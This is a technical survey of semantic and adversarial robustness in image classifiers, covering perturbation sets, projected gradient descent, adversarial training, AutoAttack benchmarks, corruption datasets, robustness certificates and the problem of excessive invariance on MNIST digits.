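# Semantic Robustness and Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning

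## What semantic robustness and adversarial robustness mean

Robustness in machine learning is a trained model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change. Research on it has split into work on adversarial robustness and work on semantic robustness. A model is adversarially robust if it answers correctly under every small change, within a stated limit, that an attacker could make to the input. It is semantically robust if it answers correctly when the input changes in ways a person could describe in terms of content, such as rain or a tilted camera, but the correct answer stays the same.

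Researchers have known since about 2013 that image classifiers can fail on pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no difference. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) observed in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that work on such alterations grew so popular that many researchers used "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" interchangeably. But images also change with weather and camera angle, without any attacker, and a model that resists one kind of change may or may not resist the other.

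### Classifiers, data and true labels

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer stores the photograph as a row of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel for a colour picture. Training fits the classifier to examples with known labels. It uses a loss, which is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) describes the standard procedure. The computer draws training examples at random, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's internal weights (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the weights a short step the opposite way. After many such steps, engineers run the classifier on test data it has not seen and count its mistakes.

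Research in this field often uses three image collections. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet contains much larger photographs, and the version used in its standard competition has 1,000 classes.

Judging whether an answer is wrong requires a source of true labels, called an oracle. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define it as a function that gives every possible input its true label, or puts it in a "garbage class" if none of the labels fits. In practice the oracle is usually a panel of people. People can label far more pictures than any data set contains, which matters because an altered picture may well be of a kind found in neither the training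 nor the test data.

### One formula, two kinds of set

Let S(x) be the perturbation set of an input x, that is, all the changed versions of x that count for the test. The robust error of a classifier f is then

Err(f, S) = E [ max over x′ in S(x) of 1{ f(x′) ≠ y } ]

where y is the true label of x, the term 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over inputs drawn from the data. An adversary looks through S(x) for a version that f gets wrong. One is enough for x to count as an error, however many of the others f gets right. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their account of attack and defence on this expression, with the loss in place of the count of 0 or 1, and traced its ancestry to the statistician Abraham Wald's work around 1940.

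For adversarial robustness, S(x) is usually a norm ball, which contains every input within a distance ε of x. A norm measures the size of a change. The l0 norm counts the changed pixels, as *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) explains, while l1 adds up the sizes of the changes and l-infinity takes the largest change to any one pixel. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is an l-infinity distance of 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

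For semantic robustness, the formula is the same, but S(x) contains transformed versions of x. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's size in each direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and an attacker limited to a norm ball can change each one separately. An attacker who rotates and shifts the image chooses only three numbers: an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance.

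Changes in lighting have no such short description. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) describes how to learn the set from examples instead, in this case photographs of scenes under different lighting. Another option is to keep the ball but measure distance differently. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), two pictures are close if they produce similar activity inside a neural network, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity.

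### Several senses of "semantic"

Authors do not agree on what makes robustness semantic. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) defines two inputs as semantically close if a separate AI model maps them to nearby points. Adversarial and semantic robustness then become the same condition with different distance measures. This definition is neat, but it relies on a second model to measure closeness in meaning, and that model can be wrong too.

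Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, use the data to identify semantic changes. They collect each input's nearest neighbours (500 in their main experiments), find the directions in which those neighbours differ most, and prove that the model's answer is stable over a region that stretches along those directions. One such change is a slightly larger or smaller lesion in an X-ray. However, a larger lesion can require a different diagnosis, so the method does not guarantee that the true label stays the same.

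Engineers who work on whole systems use "semantic" in another sense, to refer to the system's specification. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written requirement, such as that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within ten metres ahead in its lane. It then varies features that the requirement does not mention, such as the other vehicle's colour, and checks whether the system still complies. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia also tie "semantic" to the specification of the complete system, because not every misread image leads to harm.

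In this report, semantic robustness means giving the right answer under changes that a person can describe in terms of content and that leave the correct answer unchanged. A rotation is therefore a semantic change, even if an attacker chose the angle, but faint random noise is not. Semantic and adversarial robustness differ in which changes they cover, not in whether those changes are malicious or accidental.

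### Worst case and average case

Rain does not look for a classifier's weak points. For changes of that kind it often makes sense to replace the maximum in the formula with an average:

Avg(f, S) = E [ probability that f(x′) ≠ y, for x′ drawn at random from S(x) ]

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruptions such as snow, fog and blur as average accuracy, with each corruption weighted, in principle, by how often it occurs in the world. Semantic robustness thus has an average-case and a worst-case form, and a classifier's accuracy on one is weak evidence of its accuracy on the other. Engstrom and colleagues tested a standard CIFAR-10 classifier that correctly classified 92.6% of unaltered pictures and 60.9% of pictures after a random rotation and shift. When they tried a grid of rotations and shifts on each picture and kept the worst, its accuracy fell to 2.8%.

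The grid had 31 angles and five shifts in each of two directions, which makes 775 combinations. A model that failed on exactly one of them for every picture would have an average error of about 0.13% and a worst-case error of 100%. Which number matters more depends on who or what chooses the combination. But worst-case failures can be easier to find than this example suggests. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the worst of only ten random tries brought accuracy down to 20.1%.

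*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) takes a middle ground, counting an input as an error only if the model fails on more than a fraction ρ of its perturbation set. At ρ = 0.01, the imaginary model above has no errors, because one failure in 775 is below the threshold. The paper relaxes the worst-case standard because a few rare perturbations may account for most of the drawbacks of worst-case training. However, an attacker who can find those perturbations can still make the model fail.

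### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Nobody can search a norm ball by trying everything in it. With a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture has up to 17 permitted levels, which makes as many as 17 to the power of 3,072 pictures. Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for a bad one by applying the machinery of training to the picture instead of the weights:

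1. Start at x, or at a random point in the ball around it.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its sign shows, pixel by pixel, whether brightening or darkening would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: return the picture to the nearest point in the ball if it has stepped outside.
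5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

In symbols, with L for the loss, θ for the weights and Π for the projection,

x(next) = Π( x(now) + α · sign of the gradient of L(θ, x(now), y) )

Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8 when they trained on CIFAR-10. A colour value of 100 in the original picture could therefore range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and the loss keeps rising with brightness, the first five steps move it to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth step would take it to 109, but the projection brings it back to 108, where it stays after the seventh. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of the full size ε.

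PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst picture, but experiments suggest that it comes close. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. An isolated, much worse picture could still exist, so an attack can prove that a model is vulnerable but not that it is robust. For rotations and shifts, the losses do not cluster this way and gradient steps often get stuck, so Engstrom and colleagues searched a grid instead.

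Adversarial training trains a model on attacked examples. For each batch, the computer runs PGD against the current model, replaces the original pictures with the altered ones, keeps the original labels, and updates the weights to lower the loss. This combines an inner maximisation of the loss over pictures with an outer minimisation over weights. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, shows that for smooth functions a weight update computed at the worst picture lowers the worst-case loss. Common networks are not smooth in the required sense, and PGD only approximates the worst picture, so the theorem helps explain why the method works but doesn't guarantee that it will. A seven-step attack also adds seven gradient computations to every update.

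In early results, adversarial training improved accuracy under attack but lowered it on unaltered pictures. In 2017, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network built by Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. On unaltered pictures it scored 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

The procedure can also be used with sets other than norm balls. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) writes out the attack and the training loop for a generic ball, then uses a Wasserstein ball. Only the projection in step 4 changes, though it is hard to compute for some sets.

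### Why distance is not meaning

The robust-error formula compares f(x′) with y, the label of the original input. This comparison is valid only if y is still the correct label for every member of S(x). A norm ball guarantees this only to the extent that pixel distance reflects differences in meaning.

Suppose a 28-by-28 image, the size of an MNIST digit, consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between black (0) and white (1). If the pattern shifts one pixel to the right, every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel becomes black. All 784 pixels change by the maximum amount, so the l-infinity distance is 1 and the l2 distance is √784 = 28. No image is further from the original by either measure, yet anyone would say that it shows the same stripes. If the whole image is instead made a uniform mid-grey, each pixel changes by 0.5, so the l-infinity distance is 0.5 and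 the l2 distance is √(784 × 0.25) = 14. The grey image has no stripes but is only half as far from the original. Any ball around the original that is large enough to contain the shifted stripes also contains the grey image and every other possible image.

Wong and colleagues make the same point with a six-pixel image. They propose the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move and how far, so that a small shift counts as a small change and greying counts as a large one. This works for their example, but a general solution is harder to find. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if any two inputs with the same label are closer to each other than either is to an input with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class,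 you could label any new input correctly by giving it the label of its nearest example.

Two images can also be a small distance apart and depict different things. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch, at an l2 distance of 19 from the original. Random noise of the same l2 size is imperceptible. On MNIST, they turn a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels.

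| Size of change in pixels | True label | Example | Right response | Name of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Kept | Imperceptible noise on a photograph | Keep the answer | Excessive sensitivity |
| Small | Changed | Twenty pixels that turn a 3 into a 5 | Change the answer | Excessive invariance |
| Large | Kept | Stripes shifted by one pixel | Keep the answer | Excessive sensitivity |
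| Large | Changed | A photograph of a different object | Change the answer | Excessive invariance |

A model should change its answer exactly when the true label changes, however large or small the change to the input. It shows excessive sensitivity when it changes its answer although the true label has not changed, and excessive invariance when it keeps its answer although the true label has changed. Norm-bounded tests check for excessive sensitivity to small changes. If ε is less than the distance to the nearest picture with another label, a low robust error is desirable, but it doesn't cover large changes that preserve the label. If ε is greater, robust error counts the correct answer on that nearest picture as an error, so a model can score better by missing the change. Tramèr and colleagues found this happening in models with strong robustness scores on MNIST.

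### What a conflict would be

Here B is a norm ball and T is a set of semantic changes. The two kinds of robustness conflict if lowering Err(f, B) raises Err(f, T) or its average-case counterpart, or vice versa. The definitions alone do not force this conflict, because if every member of both sets keeps its original label, a classifier that agrees with the oracle everywhere has zero error on both. Requiring robustness to both sets at once is stricter than requiring it to either one, since the worst-case error on the union of B and T is at least the larger of the two separate errors and can be as large as their sum.

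If B reaches across a boundary between labels, even the oracle has a positive robust error, and a model can bring that error to zero only by misclassifying some pictures. If B doesn't cross a boundary, any conflict between accuracy and robustness must have a less absolute cause, such as the training examples, the features that a training method favours or the size of the network. For example, when Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every picture the same label, even though they could have learned to classify unaltered pictures well.

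## How each kind of robustness is measured

Any robustness test needs a perturbation set, a way to find the versions in it that the model gets wrong, and a check that those versions still fit the original label. Most researchers now use AutoAttack to test small pixel changes. Semantic changes have no equivalent standard, and methods range from trying hundreds of rotations to using an image generator to produce specific variations, such as a green truck.

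### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The result of a PGD attack depends on its step size, its number of steps and the loss it is set to raise. A researcher who chooses these badly can make a weak defence look strong. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which removes these choices by running four attacks with the same settings on every model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual training loss, and the other raises a loss built from differences between class scores, which still gives a usable gradient when the model is extremely confident. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It recolours random squares of the picture and keeps the changes that raise the loss.

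Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly before the attacks and after every one of them. Combining attacks matters because they succeed on different pictures. Suppose a model labels all 100 test pictures correctly before the attacks, and two attacks each fool it on 40, with 30 in common. Robust accuracy would be 60% with either attack alone, but 50% with both.

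RobustBench is a public ranking of defences that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. In a copy from April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model at an l-infinity limit of 8/255 had 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. The model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), was trained using 300 million synthetic images. On the same list, a network with ordinary training has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack, and the network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% and 44.04%. The best score on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, is much lower, at 75.22% on unaltered images and 42.66% under attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models in the CIFAR-10 list in July 2026, none published after 2024, so a stronger, newer model could be missing from it.

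An AutoAttack score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower the score. For example, the second-ranked CIFAR-10 model adds an extra operation to the network in first place. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the record, but an attack that worked around the extra operation when computing gradients lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the score of the same network without the operation. Another modified network fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when tested on images made to fool the original network, which itself scores 66.56%. RobustBench therefore ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found and invites adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence.

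Scores labeled AutoAttack are not always comparable either. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only three of the four attacks and a quarter of the test images, and its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

### Searching over rotations and shifts

Gradient attacks, which work well on pixels, can also search for rotations and shifts that fool a classifier. The attack calculates how the loss changes with the angle and the two shifts, then adjusts those three numbers step by step. When Engstrom and colleagues ran it for 200 steps on each picture, the standard CIFAR-10 classifier had 62.7% accuracy, so the attack did no more damage than a single random rotation and shift.

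When they plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many low peaks where a search for higher loss gets stuck, and on MNIST they also found large flat areas with no slope to follow. They suspect that having so few numbers to vary makes the problem worse. When a search can vary thousands of pixels, there is usually some direction that still increases the loss.

A weak search can change which model looks better. On MNIST, gradient search left a standard network with 79.8% accuracy and a network trained against pixel attacks with 81.2%. Grid search left the standard network with 26.0% and the pixel-trained network with 1.2%. With gradient search alone, training against pixel attacks would have seemed to improve spatial robustness slightly, when it actually reduced it sharply.

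Grid search can miss failures between grid points, because its angles were two degrees apart and the angles that cause errors do not form one continuous range. The number of images to test also grows quickly with each added transformation. Adding ten levels of zoom and ten of brightness to the 775 combinations would give 77,500 versions of every picture.

Rotation also pushes the corners of a picture out of the frame, and this lost content might explain the errors. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and retrained the networks on the bordered pictures. The standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on the grid was still only 6.6%.

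### Fixed sets of corrupted images

Fog and snow have too many details to search over this way. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead built ImageNet-C, a fixed collection of altered ImageNet pictures. They applied 15 corruptions to each picture at five levels of severity, producing 75 versions. The corruptions include three kinds of random noise, four kinds of blur, simulated snow, frost and fog, and JPEG compression. Some, such as noise, are not semantic changes in the sense used here, so a single ImageNet-C score combines robustness to semantic and non-semantic changes.

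The test is simple to run because it only requires classifying every picture and averaging the errors. Everyone uses the same files, and nobody has to search for perturbations. Small differences in how the pictures are processed can still affect the results. RobustBench once resized and cropped ImageNet-C pictures that already had the right size, and correcting this swapped the top two models in its ranking. A fixed set also doesn't measure robustness to corruptions outside it, and simulated snow may not look much like real snow. Collections of new photographs, such as ObjectNet, avoid the simulation but give less control over what changes.

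*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) measures accuracy under the worst corruption instead of the average, and compares it with accuracy under attack. It covers 76 models that label every pixel of a scene and 61 that draw boxes around objects. An l-infinity attack with the usual limit of 8/255 made almost all the pixel-labelling models fail completely, so their scores were too close to zero to show whether resistance to attack goes with resistance to corruption. Under l2 attacks, which left a wider spread of scores, resistance to attack and resistance to corruption were positively but not strongly correlated.

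### Generated and edited images

With image generators, researchers can test changes that no formula describes. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from a sentence naming an object and produce a picture of it that classifiers get wrong. They use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over many small steps, guided by the text. At each step, their method nudges the unfinished picture to raise the loss of a substitute classifier. It also keeps the picture within a set distance of the one the generator would otherwise have made. They then test the finished pictures on other classifiers.

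With one such substitute, average accuracy across six classifiers fell to 15.1%. Some of those errors were slight, like mistaking a great white shark for a tiger shark. In a second version of the test, only answers outside a broader category counted as mistakes, and accuracy was 35.2%.

SEFAR, the testing method of Mozumder and colleagues, gives experts more control over what changes. They write down features that should not affect the outcome and arrange them in trees: a vehicle in front has a type and a colour, a type may be truck, bus or sedan, and so on. The test then runs in rounds:

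1. Take pictures on which the system already meets its written requirement.
2. Have an image editor change one feature and leave the rest of the scene alone.
3. Run the system on the edited pictures and collect those on which it breaks the requirement.
4. Ask a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, what differs between each original and its edited version, and group similar descriptions.
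5. Use the groups to choose more specific features for the next round.

The method outputs a list of features with pictures that show each failure. For the rule against accelerating towards a close vehicle ahead, the driving model failed on 39.7% of tests in which that vehicle turned green, 11.3% in which it turned blue and 10.5% in which it became a truck. The method also found a problem with teal, which was not in the experts' tree.

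On average, 16.3% of the tests revealed a failure. This is not an estimate of how often such systems fail, because Mozumder and colleagues left out several combinations of requirement and feature for which the first round of edits caused no failures. The method also depends on the experts correctly judging what is irrelevant. If the rule is never to pass a stopped school bus, an edit that turns the bus into a sedan makes the rule inapplicable, so driving past it is not a failure.

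### Certificates

A certificate proves that no member of the perturbation set changes the model's answer, which a failed attack does not prove.

For norm balls, one approach calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If each pixel may vary by ε, the computer works out the lowest and highest value each unit in the network can take, layer by layer, up to the class scores. For example, a unit that computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score of the chosen class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the answer cannot change. The calculation ignores that a and b may never reach their extremes together, so the ranges grow too wide and many robust pictures get no certificate. Slower methods split the perturbation set into pieces until they can determine whether the answer can change within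 each one.

Randomised smoothing takes another route and changes the classifier itself. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the picture and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, the vote cannot change within an l2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The computer has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

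Certificates give a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is between those two figures. The model labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

Rotation can be described by a formula, and researchers have extended both approaches to ranges of angles. Changes in weather have no such formula, so earlier methods represented them by moving through the internal coordinates of an image generator, which requires many training images for each kind of change. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) replaces those images with a pair of short texts.

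Their method works on models such as CLIP, which turn each picture and each text into a vector of length 1. CLIP labels a picture with the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to it, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The certificate for a picture of gyoza (Japanese dumplings) becoming more triangular takes these steps:

1. Write one text that describes gyoza and another that describes triangular gyoza. Their two vectors define a plane.
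2. Split the picture's vector into a part that lies in this plane, of length r, and a remainder z⊥ at right angles to it.
3. Turn the part in the plane through an angle φ and leave the remainder alone. This gives r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥, where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the plane.
4. For each pair of classes, write the difference between their similarities to the turned vector. It always has the form m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C, so the angles at which it equals zero follow directly.
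5. Sort those angles. Between one and the next, the answer cannot change.

In this example, the answer stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way to "triangular" and then becomes "samosa".

The algebra is exact for a path through vectors, but the vector of a real photograph of triangular gyoza may lie some distance from that path. Yang and colleagues allow for this with a misalignment budget δ, assuming that a picture and a text with matching meanings are never more than δ apart. They certify an angle only if the margin between the top-scoring class and each other class is greater than δ times the distance between the two classes' text vectors.

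Suppose A = 0.10, B = −0.20 and C = 0.05. The margin is 0.15 at 0 degrees and falls to zero at 39.5 degrees, where the answer changes. If the two text vectors are 0.5 apart and δ is 0.1, the margin must exceed 0.05, so the certificate ends at 26.6 degrees. Between 26.6 and 53.1 degrees, the answer could be either class.

Yang and colleagues did not estimate δ for real pictures, which would have required more annotation. They tried a range of values and found, as expected, that less of the path could be certified with larger budgets. Because all the vectors have length 1, the margin cannot exceed the distance between the two text vectors, so a budget of 1 or more certifies nothing. A distance of 1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5, but CLIP usually gives a photograph and its correct caption a similarity nearer 0.3, which means they are more than 1 apart. Taken literally, the assumption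 therefore requires a budget too large to certify anything. Certificates with smaller budgets still cover deviations within those budgets, but only comparison with real pictures can show whether deviations stay that small.

The comparisons so far are mixed. Yang and colleagues calculated the share of the path over which the model's answer stayed the same, and compared it with the share along a path fitted to real photographs. The two shares differed by an average of 11.3 percentage points for the colour of cars and 26.8 for the viewpoint of aircraft.

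### Confirming that the label survived

Researchers who limit perturbations to a small norm ball usually assume that the original label still applies. They can't assume this for generated and edited images, and asking people to check every image is slow, so they often use another model to check the labels.

Mozumder and colleagues trained classifiers to check whether edited driving scenes still met the conditions of each requirement. Across all their data sets, 93.4% of edited pictures passed automatic checks of this kind. However, the driving classifiers were right only 94.5% of the time on average, so their error rate was about as large as the share of bad pictures they were meant to measure. The lowest pass rate was 71.4%, for changes in the density of trees. After looking at samples from that group, Mozumder and colleagues concluded that the pictures were fine and the classifiers were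 wrong.

Using the tested model to create the reference it is tested against is even riskier. Yang and colleagues used the vision-language model's similarity scores to rank real photographs by attributes such as roundness. If those scores measure roundness incorrectly, the reference sequence will contain the same errors.

An attack can fool the judge as well as the target. CLIP scores are often used to check that a picture matches its description, but CLIP is a neural network and can be fooled too. Hu and colleagues made pictures of vehicles to fool one version of CLIP, then had other versions classify them as police car, ambulance, taxi or school bus. Depending on the version, the attack succeeded on 28% to 63% of the vehicles that the version recognised in a harmless picture. A CLIP judge would have rejected many of these pictures even if a person could see that they were good likenesses.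 An attacker who optimised against the judge could cause the opposite error, a high score for a picture that doesn't match its description.

Hu and colleagues address this by having the generator produce a harmless twin for every adversarial picture. An attack counts as successful only if the classifier labels the twin correctly and the adversarial picture incorrectly. The relative success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of correctly labelled twins. If the classifier labels 80 of 100 twins correctly but mislabels the adversarial pictures paired with 60 of those 80, the rate is 75%.

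This makes a large difference for three-dimensional objects, which current generators render less convincingly. The classifier recognised only 21.5% of the harmless objects and 2.8% of the adversarial ones. Most of the failures would have happened without an attack, although the attack succeeded on 92.2% of the objects the classifier could recognise. A separate measure of visual similarity checks that the twins look alike. It relies less on understanding content than a CLIP score does, so an attacker has less to exploit. The method still assumes that the generator is not rewarded for making a twin that tricks the classifier into the right answer.

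### How the choice of measure can create a conflict

To test whether training a model to resist pixel noise has made it worse at handling rotation, engineers could rotate each of 100 pictures left and right, then compare the model with an ordinary one on the rotated pictures.

The ordinary model labels 90 of the originals correctly. It gets both rotated versions right for 50 of these and just one right for the other 40. It mislabels the remaining ten originals and gives them new wrong labels after both rotations. The adversarially trained model labels 70 originals correctly. It gets both rotated versions right for 60 of these and neither right for the other ten. It gives each of the remaining 30 pictures the same wrong label in all three positions.

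| Measure | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model | Apparent effect of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on rotated pictures | 140/200 = 70% | 120/200 = 60% | Harm |
| Average accuracy divided by accuracy on originals | 70/90 = 78% | 60/70 = 86% | Benefit |
| Rotated pictures with an unchanged answer | 140/200 = 70% | 180/200 = 90% | Benefit |
| Pictures correct in both rotations (worst case) | 50/100 = 50% | 60/100 = 60% | Benefit |

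Each row after the first changes one choice, and that change alone makes a conflict between the two kinds of robustness look like a benefit.

Something similar happens with real models. On randomly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 pictures, Engstrom and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy for a standard network and 58.3% for one trained against l-infinity attacks. But the second network was also less accurate on unmodified pictures, at 80.2% against 92.6%, so it kept 73% of its original accuracy while the standard network kept 66%. It was also more accurate under the worst rotation and shift in the grid for each picture, at 6.0% against 2.8%, though neither network would be of much use at that level.

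Using ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that networks had become more accurate on corrupted pictures between AlexNet, from 2012, and the later ResNets. But the amount of error the corruptions added to each network's error on clean pictures had barely decreased.

Raw accuracy usually matters most to someone who relies on a model, because a wrong answer does the same damage whether or not the model would also have been wrong on the original input. Relative accuracy is more useful for isolating the effect of a training method, but it can make a model that was poor from the start look better than it is. Counting unchanged answers is even riskier, because a model that gives every picture the same label scores 100%.

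Relative measures also depend on the baseline. Dividing by a model's own clean accuracy hides any accuracy the model lost in becoming robust. *VanillaBench* therefore compares each robust model's clean accuracy with that of an ordinary model of the same architecture, and with the best and median results on public leaderboards.

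## Robust models that ignore changes of meaning

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer throughout a norm ball around each training image. If the ball also contains images of something else, the model learns to ignore the difference. Pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning, so a ball large enough to include harmless shifts and rotations tends to include images with a different correct label too, while a smaller ball excludes those shifts and rotations. This is the most direct way adversarial robustness could conflict with sensitivity to meaning, and the best evidence for it comes from handwritten digits.

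### Different pictures with identical outputs

Networks can miss changes of meaning even without adversarial training. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns a picture's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information, then computes its answer from only a few of them (10 for MNIST and 1,000 for ImageNet). To attack the classifier, they combined the answer numbers of one picture with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

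The reversible network was about as accurate on ImageNet as a standard ResNet-18, so poor training does not explain the failure. A gradient search also produced such pictures for an ordinary ResNet-152, but the outputs matched only approximately.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the usual training loss, because it does little to make a network use other features once it has found some that predict the label. They added one pixel to every MNIST training digit, whose position indicated the digit's class. A ResNet's error rate was zero with the pixel present and 73.8% without it. They then trained a second classifier to predict the label from the outputs that the network didn't use for classification, and trained the network to make that classifier fail. In the reversible network, this reduced the error rate without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%.

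The follow-up paper *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2019) examines whether adversarial robustness makes the problem worse. In the extreme case it does, because a classifier that gives every picture the same label is perfectly stable but misses every change of meaning. A more realistic case is an MNIST classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so rounding reduces accuracy only a little and removes most changes smaller than 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. But it also erases a grey stroke of brightness 0.45, which a person can see. If that stroke turns a 1 into a 4, the classifier still labels the image as a 1.

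### Why no radius is right

Tramèr and colleagues turned this into a general argument. Let f be the classifier, O the oracle and x an input that f labels correctly. They define two kinds of adversarial example x* within a distance ε of x:

- In a sensitivity example, f(x*) ≠ f(x). The definition assumes that the true label has stayed the same.
- In an invariance example, f(x*) = f(x), but O(x*) ≠ O(x), and x* still has a proper label and is not in the garbage class.

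Invariance examples need the limit on distance because, without it, any 8 that the model misclassifies as a 3 would count as an altered version of every 3 in the data set.

For each input there is a smallest change that gives it another proper label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is a label other than O(x) }

Suppose x is an image of a 3, the nearest image of a 5 is at distance 4, and the same 3 shifted by two pixels is at distance 9. Training with a radius of 3 doesn't cover the shifted image, so the model may misclassify it. Any radius large enough to cover the shifted image also covers the 5, and the model can then reach zero robust error only by classifying that 5 as a 3.

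Any model that meets the training goal at x must make a mistake if the radius is above ε*(x), but may avoid one if the radius is below it. With a smaller radius, the model could still handle the shifted digit correctly, perhaps because its training data included shifted digits, and the oracle itself makes neither kind of error. The argument therefore shows that a norm ball is not enough, but not that every model must fail in one way or the other.

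A distance aligned with the oracle would avoid the problem, but anyone who had one would already have a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues also prove the converse. Given a perfect classifier, you can construct an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if their labels match and 1 if they don't.

But perfect alignment would require a sloppy 3 that almost passes for a 5 to be closer to every other 3, however different in style, than to the 5 it resembles. Human judgements of similarity would probably fail this test too. Adversarial training only needs a set around each training picture that stays within that picture's class. An approximate distance, or a radius that varies between pictures, might provide that in most cases. A single radius for a whole data set is harder to justify, because Jacobsen and colleagues found in their 2019 experiments that some pairs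 of digits are easier to turn into each other than others.

### Altered digits and forty judges

To test the argument, Tramèr and colleagues needed pictures with a new true label close to the original. They chose MNIST because it was the only image collection on which models had learned to withstand large perturbations. Their method for changing as few pixels as possible works as follows:

1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and collect all training digits with other labels.
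2. Rotate these by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to six pixels, and shear and resize them. Keep the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, perhaps a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the brightness scale, and group these pixels into clusters.
4. Copy different combinations of clusters into the 8. Use an image generator to score how plausible each result is as a 3, and keep the best.

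The last two steps roughly halve the number of changed pixels. Successful examples differed from the original in 25.9 of 784 pixels on average. The simpler method for the l-infinity norm moves every pixel as far towards the target digit as a limit of 0.3 or 0.4 allows. Neither method uses the model under attack. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limits.

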